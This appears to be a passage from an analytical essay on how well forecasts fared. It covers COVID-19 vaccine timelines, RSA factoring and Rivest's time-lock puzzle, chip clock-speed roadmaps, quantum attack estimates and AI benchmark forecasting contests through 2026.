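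The June specialists did better than this, even though they were forecasting earlier and with less information, but the comparison is rough because the end points differ. The model was also slow to reflect good news. In late November, after Pfizer and Moderna had both reported efficacy above 90%, the Center for Global Development's *Launching an Interactive Webtool to Analyse the COVID-19 Vaccine Portfolio* moved the median approval date only from April to March 2021. The model's developers raised the two vaccines' chance of completing their trials to 90% but did not change the timetable, and Europe approved the first of them about four weeks later.

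The experts were wrong mainly about the timetable. They thought the most likely durations were nine months for phase 3, the final trial stage, and three months for approval. Pfizer had results less than four months after its large trial began. Regulators in the United States and Europe then took an average of 21 days to review vaccines for emergency use, according to *Quantitative Benefit–Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccines Using the Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*.

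Forecasters on the website Metaculus adjusted more quickly. On 13 November, four days after Pfizer's announcement, their median date for a normal approval was January 2021, close to the date of the European conditional approval, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting COVID-19* (2020). But their 80% range ended in June 2021, two months before the FDA gave its first full approval, so whether they were right depends on which approval counts as normal. Their 80% range for when an effective vaccine would reach 10 million people was December 2020 to May 2021, and this happened in January. These forecasts came after the hardest question had been answered, so they don't show whether forecasters could have set better bounds in June.

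### How overlapping work and money shortened the timetable

The development times of earlier vaccines suggested a very long wait for a COVID-19 vaccine. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from August 2020, noted that the rotavirus vaccine took 15 years and the influenza vaccine 28, and called 12 to 18 months "highly optimistic". But past timetables partly reflect what companies were willing to pay for. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, specialists ranked problems with the return on investment first among the obstacles to developing vaccines in general.

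Companies normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. Testing a vaccine and then preparing to manufacture it takes as long as the two stages combined. Doing both at once takes only as long as the slower stage, but a failed trial then wastes the money spent on manufacturing. McDonnell's experts gave a well-funded COVID-19 vaccine only a 46% chance of passing phase 3.

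Governments made that gamble easier. In July 2020, before Pfizer's large trial had begun, the United States promised the company $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal money for research, but it had a guaranteed buyer if the vaccine worked. Zimmer, Thomas and Gelles (2020) reported in the New York Times that when the first results came out, Pfizer expected to have made enough vaccine for 15 to 20 million people by the end of the year.

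Overlapping the trial phases also saved time. McDonnell's experts noted that some companies were running the first two phases together, or all three. The model's shortest phase lengths, each the 20th percentile of the experts' answers, add up to 12 months from laboratory work to approval, while the most likely lengths add up to 27. BioNTech, the German company that designed the Pfizer vaccine, started work in late January 2020 and received US emergency authorisation about ten and a half months later.

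Backing several candidates also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. McDonnell and colleagues picked out six vaccines, each with a 22 to 35% chance of approval by September 2023, and the chance that at least one would succeed was 86%. Similarly, if six independent candidates each have a 10% chance of finishing by a certain day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A date that is a sound 10% bound for one company is therefore one that the whole field has a nearly even chance of meeting. The June specialists may have overlooked this, but Kane and colleagues did not ask them how they chose their dates.

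Forecasts of supply were even less accurate. McDonnell and colleagues expected that it would take until at least December 2021 for the world to make 115 million doses, enough for its health workers. They acknowledged that emergency authorisation might speed things up in some countries but thought manufacturing limits would remain. By mid-2021, health services had given nearly 3 billion doses, according to STAT's *12 lessons COVID-19 taught us about developing vaccines during a pandemic*. In the October model, companies could prepare their factories early but did not start commercial production until after approval. The developers added an option for earlier production in November.

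Vaccine supply was much slower in poorer countries. COVAX, an international scheme to share vaccines fairly, aimed to procure two billion doses by the end of 2021, according to the Center for Global Development's *Lessons for R&D and Manufacturing Investment for Equitable COVID-19 and Pandemic Response*. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022.

### Why the trial finished early

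A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, so its length depends on how fast the virus is spreading. Suppose *N* people have all received their doses, half of them a placebo. If each unvaccinated person has a chance *a* of falling ill in a given month and the vaccine prevents a share *e* of cases, the number of months needed to reach *n* cases is

*t* = 2*n* / (*N* × *a* × (2 − *e*)).

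A trial with 44,000 participants, a 90% effective vaccine and a 0.3% monthly chance of illness would reach 94 cases in about 1.3 months. If the virus spread half as fast, it would take 2.6 months. According to Scientific American, Pfizer's trial benefited from a surge in infections, with nearly a million new US cases in the week before the announcement.

Pfizer's result could have come sooner. The company had planned to look at the data after 32 cases, and its chief executive had hoped for an answer in October. The FDA doubted so few would be enough, so the company decided to wait for 62. There were 94 by the time the outside reviewers met. The FDA also wanted two months of safety data before authorisation, and neither more money nor more infections could shorten that wait.

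The vaccine also worked much better than most experts expected. McDonnell's experts predicted an average efficacy of 61% for the first vaccines, and the most optimistic thought 75 to 80% was possible. With 94 cases across two groups of equal size, efficacy above 90% means that at most eight of the cases were in the vaccinated group. A weaker vaccine might have needed many more cases to satisfy the regulator.

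### What the specialists could have known in June

Some reasons for the speed were already visible when Kane and colleagues ran their survey. Researchers had studied the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and they understood the spike protein that many of the vaccines targeted. Pfizer and BioNTech had worked together on a flu vaccine since 2018 and had announced their COVID-19 partnership in March. The United States had made a vaccine deal with AstraZeneca in May. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020), which covered data up to the end of June, reported expert estimates of 12 to 18 months for a fast-tracked vaccine.

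In June, no regulator had ever approved a vaccine based on messenger RNA, the genetic material in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and no one knew whether one would protect people against this virus. Pfizer received a large order in July and expanded its trial from 30,000 to 44,000 people in September, and infections surged in the autumn. The specialists could not have predicted all of this, but a soonest date should allow for good luck. It was plausible in June that a trial would start in July, recruit quickly and run during a surge.

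### The setbacks they expected

Kane and colleagues also asked about two possible setbacks. The specialists' median estimates were a 40% chance that the first large trial in the United States or Canada would fail to show that the vaccine worked, and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest safety label.

Neither happened. The first trial succeeded, and the updated heart inflammation warnings that the FDA (2025) required for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were not boxed. That December, the agency's commissioner said it had no plans to add a boxed warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Chief Says No Plans to Put Boxed Warning on Covid Vaccines* (2025). If the two risks were independent, the specialists' figures gave a 42% chance of avoiding both, so the outcome is little evidence against their estimates. The 30% chance of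 a boxed warning looks high, however, because such warnings on vaccines are "exceedingly rare", as an infectious disease physician told Scientific American.

Other developers ran into trouble. AstraZeneca halted its phase 3 trial in September 2020 and Johnson & Johnson halted its own in October, according to *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Sanofi had a setback and Merck's effort failed. These problems didn't delay the first vaccine, because Pfizer's trial continued.

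The specialists' fear of setbacks helps explain their late best guesses, since a 40% chance that the first trial fails should push back the expected date. But it does not explain their soonest dates, which should already have assumed that the first trial would succeed.

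## How long codes and computing puzzles were expected to last

Cryptographers seem to have an easier question than the vaccine specialists, who had to guess how companies, regulators and a virus would behave. Cryptographers can count the steps in a calculation and divide by the speed of a computer. Ronald Rivest of MIT did this in 1977 for RSA, an encryption method he had just invented with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Each RSA key contains a large public number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. Rivest estimated that finding them for a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

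That August, a Scientific American column printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 for the solution. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the number in April 1994 with about 600 volunteers.

### Why 40 quadrillion years became seven months

Rivest assumed an imaginary machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, and reduce the result to a remainder, in a billionth of a second. In 40 quadrillion years it would do about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. Rivest could not remember where this number came from, but Atkins and colleagues suggest an explanation. Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest with a published analysis at the time, needs about 4√*p* multiplications to find a prime factor *p*. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most

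4 × √(10⁶³) ≈ 1.3 × 10³².

This is a tenth of Rivest's figure, so he may have written one zero too many.

The volunteers used a later method, the quadratic sieve, which involves finding two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, 90² and 7² differ by 8,051, so 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. No one can spot such a pair directly for a very large number, so the program collects partial matches (8.4 million for RSA-129) and combines some of them into pairs of squares. Each pair has an even chance of revealing the factors, and the fourth pair revealed those of RSA-129.

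The work grows roughly in line with

*L*(*n*) = exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)).

Near 129 digits, adding two digits makes the quadratic sieve about 1.5 times slower and the rho method about 3.2 times slower. The table, based on figures from Atkins and colleagues, separates the causes of the forecast's error. It leaves out the small difference between 125 and 129 digits.

| Step | Time needed | Change |
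|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate, on his imaginary machine | 40 quadrillion years | |
| Correct the probable slip | 4 quadrillion years | 10 times shorter |
| Switch to the quadratic sieve | About half a day | About 3 × 10¹⁸ times shorter |
| Use one good workstation from 1994 | 120 years | About 86,000 times longer |
| Share the work among more than 1,600 machines | About 7 months | About 200 times shorter |

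Better methods account for nearly all of the gap. Faster machines explain none of it, because Rivest had assumed a computer far beyond anything available in 1994. Scientific American's *Record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes the estimate as based on the technology of the day, though only the algorithm was.

Faster computers made the attack practical. A typical minicomputer of 1977 ran at about one million instructions per second (1 mips), compared with 35 mips for the workstation in the table. It would have needed about 4,000 years even with the quadratic sieve. Progress since 1994 has been much greater. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) lists a time of 256 hours for factoring a 130-digit number on one core of a modern processor, using an improved version of the sieve.

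Forecasts were much more accurate when the factoring method stayed the same. Researchers extrapolated from a 116-digit factorization that a 120-digit number would take 950 mips-years, and it took about 825. (A mips-year is the work done in a year by a computer that runs one million instructions per second.) A similar extrapolation predicted 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, which took 4,000 to 6,000. Atkins and colleagues then estimated that a 512-bit number, which has 155 digits, would take their program at least 500,000 mips-years, but they warned that a newer method, the number field sieve, might do better. In 1999 another team used that method to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 mips-years.

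The inventors sounded certain in 1977 that no one would ever recover the message. Cook notes a tension between the long estimate and the small prize in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*. The prize's terms were even more cautious, because the offer expired on 1 April 1982, and no one solved the challenge before then. The mathematician Richard Guy had made a milder prediction in 1976, writing that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers before the end of the century. The formula above implies that a 1994 workstation could have factored an 80-digit number in about two days.

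### A puzzle built to last 35 years

In April 1999 Rivest tried to hit a particular date. MIT's computer science laboratory was sealing a time capsule for about 35 years, and he designed a puzzle that should take that long to solve. The solver starts with 2 and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit number *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, compares this to asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. He could take a shortcut himself because he knew the primes *p* and *q* that make up *n*:

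2^(2^*t*) mod *n* = 2^*e* mod *n*, where *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

To choose *t*, he added up the squarings a computer could do in each of the 35 years. He estimated 3,000 a second for 1999, or about 95 billion in the year. He assumed that speeds would rise by about 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year afterwards. The total is 79.7 trillion squarings, which would have taken a 1999 computer 842 years.

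Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved Rivest's time-lock puzzle in 2019, 15 years early. His computation took three and a half years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. That implies an average of about 720,000 squarings a second, around eleven times the speed Rivest had allowed for those years. Fabrot lost little by starting late, because Rivest's schedule placed only about 14% of the work before 2016.

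Rivest wrongly assumed that squarings would speed up only as fast as processor clocks, which set how many cycles a chip completes each second. He took his growth rates from an industry roadmap in which clock speeds rose 13-fold to about 10 GHz by 2012, and he guessed that they would rise another fivefold by 2034. Clock speeds actually rose far less. Fabrot's desktop processor ran at no more than 4 GHz, about five times the roadmap's starting point, but it did squarings 240 times as fast as Rivest's 1999 figure, so it did nearly 50 times as much useful work per cycle.

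The move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors explains about a factor of four, because 64-bit processors need a quarter as many small multiplications. The rest must have come from better multiplication circuits and software. Rivest had based his starting speed on a program in Java, a fairly slow language for this kind of work, so some of that gain was probably already available in 1999.

Rivest judged the puzzle's design to have come within a factor of two, according to diyhpl.us' *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. That is fair for the opening date, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35, but the error in computing speed was much larger. A second team, using specially programmed chips, was about to finish the same calculation after roughly two months of computing, which implies about 15 million squarings a second.

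### Processor clocks that stopped speeding up

The roadmaps themselves, by contrast, overestimated progress. In 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip companies from several countries wrote together, projected that high-performance chips would run at 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and almost 29 GHz in 2016. The fastest commercial processors of 2016 ran at about 5 GHz.

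Heat was the main obstacle. The power a chip uses in switching is roughly proportional to

*C* × *V*² × *f*,

where *C* is the capacitance that it switches, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which left room for faster clocks. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower it much without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. With the voltage fixed, doubling the clock speed doubles the heat. Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004, and chip makers turned to putting several processors on one chip.

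The roadmap's figures for different years all depended on the same trend, so they count as about one slow-side miss. The puzzle shows why a planner should be careful with such a miss. Someone who correctly foresaw that clock speeds would stop rising might have expected the puzzle to last far beyond 2034, since it would have taken about 160 years at Fabrot's clock speed if computers still did only as much work per cycle as in 1999.

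### RSA in 2026

A team factored a 768-bit RSA number in December 2009 and judged that a 1,024-bit one would be about a thousand times harder. The record was then broken twice in September 2026. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that a team at the company Cognition used an AI coding system to factor the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September, and that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit RSA-896 sixteen days later.

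Both runs used the number field sieve without changes. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) credits AI with the engineering and estimates that it took a quarter to an eighth of the usual time. It estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would cost about $30 million and describes the 2,048-bit numbers in common use as roughly 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

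In Google DeepMind's results of November 2026, AI agents repeated an attack that forges a digital signature for an older 1,024-bit key without finding the key's secret primes. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, reports that another group had carried out the attack in September, using 1,380 core-years (years of work by one processor core) over five months. DeepMind's agents needed 391 core-years and 3.2 days, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Most of the reduction came from better code and organization. The agents had up to 300,000 cores and attacked a software simulation, whereas the earlier group had attacked a real security device.

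The forgery works only if the attacker can get the device to sign about four billion chosen inputs. Factoring the same key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years. DeepMind also found that one common format for padding signatures gives no extra protection when the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes.

A second DeepMind paper proposes a cheaper way to factor many 1,024-bit keys. Preparation would cost about as much as breaking one key does now, and each key would then cost about a thirtieth of that. If breaking one key now costs $30 million, breaking a hundred would cost about $130 million instead of $3 billion. No one has implemented the method yet, and the estimated saving comes from a mathematical model.

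These results strengthen the case for retiring 1,024-bit keys, which US standards already bar for new signatures. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that they do not threaten 2,048-bit keys. For anyone planning a defence, the change in pace may matter more than the change in cost, because five months of work became less than four days without a new algorithm.

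Stronger reason to doubt the estimates for longer keys emerged within a month. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). Five days later, a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) said that researchers there and at OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public but moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

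They also urged others to adopt the new post-quantum standards faster, which suggests the weaknesses are in RSA or the other older methods those standards replace. The figure of 10¹¹ depends on the number field sieve still being the best attack, which may no longer be true.

### Quantum attacks on RSA-2048

A large quantum computer could factor RSA numbers using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The computer's basic units, physical qubits, are error-prone, so engineers would have to combine hundreds or more of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 have fallen steeply. The figures up to 2025 are from Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*.

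| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion |
| 2019 | 20 million |
| 2025 | Under 1 million |
| 2026 | Under 100,000 |

Part of the 2025 reduction came from accepting an attack that takes up to a week instead of eight hours. The 2026 figure, from the company Iceberg Quantum, relies on error-correcting codes that require links between distant qubits, which may be hard to build. The number of operations needed is also falling. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), which used a language model to help design the calculation, brings the expected number of Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive basic operations, below a billion with 2,433 logical qubits.

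From 2012 to 2025, the number of physical qubits needed for an attack halved about every 16 months, and this decline alone can make a forecast of the attack's date wrong by years. Suppose an attack needs a thousand times more qubits than the largest machine has, and machines double in size every two years. Closing that gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, if the requirement stays fixed. If the requirement also keeps halving every 16 months, it takes eight years.

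The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks quantum specialists when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. In 2024, 32 specialists gave on average a 19 to 34% chance that this would happen within ten years. In 2025, 26 specialists gave 28 to 49%. The averages are ranges because respondents chose from bands of probability. Even the lowest figure is well above 10%, so the panel's 10% bound, the date by which it saw a 10% chance of such a machine, falls before 2034, possibly by several years.

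This bound is unresolved. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that no quantum computer has come close to factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number, and that today's machines are still too small and error-prone. The article also describes results from Google and the start-up Oratomic that could bring the threat closer than many scientists had predicted. Falling estimates make an early date more likely, but the specialists would not be wrong if the machine took until 2050.

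Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum encryption. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, a cryptographer asks how much margin that leaves before an attack becomes possible and points out that Google's paper on the attack hardly addresses this.

The replacements also carry some risk. Anthropic has found a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, concludes that against these standards as they stand, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the switch to the new standards.

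### What kind of claim each estimate was

Only some of these estimates were worst-case bounds, so a simple count of the misses would mislead.

| Estimate | Kind of claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No one will ever read the RSA-129 message | True bound | Fast-side miss |
| 40 quadrillion years to factor 125 digits | True bound, for the best method of 1977 | Probably ten times too high for that method |
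| No regular factoring of 80-digit numbers before 2001 | True bound, loosely worded | Fast-side miss |
| 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129 | Central estimate | About right |
| 35 years for the time-lock puzzle | Design target | Solved 15 years early |
| 29 GHz processors by 2016 | Design target | Slow-side miss |
| 20 million qubits for RSA-2048 | Central estimate for one design | Later designs need far fewer |
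| 19 to 34% chance of a quantum attack by 2034 | Probability, which implies a 10% bound | Unresolved |

The best known attack on a code sets an upper limit on the computation needed to break it. Defenders tend to treat this as a lower limit, which is correct only if no better attack exists. New discoveries can only reduce the computation needed, because attackers can always use the old method. Estimates of how long a code will last are therefore likely to underestimate progress more often than hardware estimates do, since hardware progress can stall, as processor clock speeds did.

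## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Researchers measure progress in AI by scoring systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Forecasts of these scores are easier to check than estimates of how long a code will last, because the forecaster names a number and a date, and the result is usually public soon after that date.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 forecasters gave probabilities for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise what happens in short videos and identify images altered to fool them.

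| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position relative to the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

Two of the four scores rose faster than the forecast range allowed. The MATH score was close to the 52% that the forecasters had expected three years later, in June 2025.

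The contest had weaknesses. Prizes came to only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide some ranges could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to forecast 2026 MATH scores using a tool without those limits. The 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Chance timing also affected how the MATH forecast turned out. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. When a single model can raise a score this much, a sound range has to include both the old record and the possible new one.

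A second round of forecasts, made in summer 2022, had mixed results. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered forecasts this time, and the results fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles, respectively. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's range for MATH contained the result, but its median for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside its range. Steinhardt had warned that this median looked too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models would probably give 74.2%.

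### The 2022 tournament

The tournament that produced the overoptimistic forecasts for green hydrogen and air capture also included questions about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

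| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least this good, the actual results exceeded the superforecasters' 10% bound on three of the four questions and the experts' on one. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one or two independent misses than to four. The experts' record looks tolerable on this evidence, because events with a 25% chance happen fairly often, but the superforecasters' record is harder to excuse.

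The superforecasters also started from outdated information. In the first stage, in about July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and says the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the failed Hypermind forecasts as a warning not to underestimate progress.

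The olympiad result may exaggerate how wrong forecasters were about AI's ability. Models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Harder problems could have delayed the gold medal, though probably not for long, because several AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026.

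Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, but even the medians did not beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

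### Computing power and publications

Forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, covering benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers on various topics, and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had a clear answer.

To check for bias, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (2023) found the percentile of each forecast at which the actual value fell. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. They were roughly even across all the questions, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated the economic indicators.

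When a Metaculus forecast was too optimistic, the result fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, results between the 10th and the 50th would be four times as common as results below the 10th. The ranges were therefore also much too narrow on the slow side, at least for some kinds of question.

An older set of Metaculus questions had the same problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes 16 questions with numerical answers. Only two of the answers fell inside the middle 50% of the forecast, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about 0.2% of the time. Progress was faster than the forecast range in eight of the misses and slower in six.

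Some of the slow-side misses are weak evidence about AI. The computing questions included the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

### The 2025 survey

A survey by the website AI Digest produced the most accurate benchmark forecasts so far. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. They were far from typical. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that those machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

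Respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025, along with two real-world figures. They could also add an 80% range to each forecast, and between 111 and 149 people gave a usable range for each question.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
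| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

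The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. The OSWorld forecast was off by nearly 13 points, though it had looked close before Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch AI's coverage figure may still be based on the old score.

On average, the 80% ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time. This is far better than experts did in most of the elicitations described above, but the figure is based on only five outcomes. Forecasters who chose to add a range may also have been more careful than the rest.

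The median FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, because early and late respondents erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of about 25% was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. Roughly a third of respondents answered before the announcement, judging by the figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

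Outdated information also contributed to the error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges. If respondents had added the 27-point gain they expected to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, halving the 20-point error. Some respondents had also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because these might attract scrutiny.

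The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but that explains less of the error. The corrected figure for combined revenue at the end of 2024 is about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. These respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, but forecast only about half the actual revenue.

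They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers posed by its models.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

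If the three settled questions were independent, these forecasts would imply a 12% chance of three increases. The same improvements in AI drive all three, so the chance is probably higher, and the result is only mildly surprising. The clearest error was about weapons, where many respondents doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with only basic training. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to do so.

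OpenAI complicated that judgment by replacing its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest initially expected to cancel the weapons question along with the one on persuasion. A planner who uses a company's own ratings as a warning sign faces the same difficulty, because the company can change the definitions.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, closed a new survey on 25 January 2026. It collected forecasts through the end of the year on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Other forecasts for 2026 can already be partly checked.

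Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made one of these forecasts in mid-January. She forecast the longest "time horizon" of any AI model, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, based on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take human experts. The longest was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

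In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the January forecast much too conservative and guesses that the time horizon will pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can still measure it. The 12-hour estimate was still below the forecast's whole range, so calling the forecast too conservative was a judgment about future progress.

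In April and May, superforecasters and experts made their own forecasts of the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts expected by December had come in less than three weeks.

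Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 look better calibrated. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these forecasts as of 13 August. By then, AI had completed, or probably completed, three of the five likelier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, creating a simple visual novel and solving the hardest olympiad problem. It had arguably completed one of the harder five, producing work worthy of a top mathematics journal, but had not organised a wedding or made a festival-quality short film.

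Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, we would expect about four of the likelier tasks and one of the harder ones to be achieved by the end of December. With more than four months left, three of the likelier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones had been achieved. That is a little ahead of schedule, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong.

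### Whether forecasters have corrected

Median forecasts have clearly improved since 2021, when the one for MATH was too low by a factor of four. Forecasters may not have learned from their mistakes, though, because each contest attracted different people. The 2025 respondents were enthusiasts who already expected fast progress, and they did well in a year when progress was fast. Even among them, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later.

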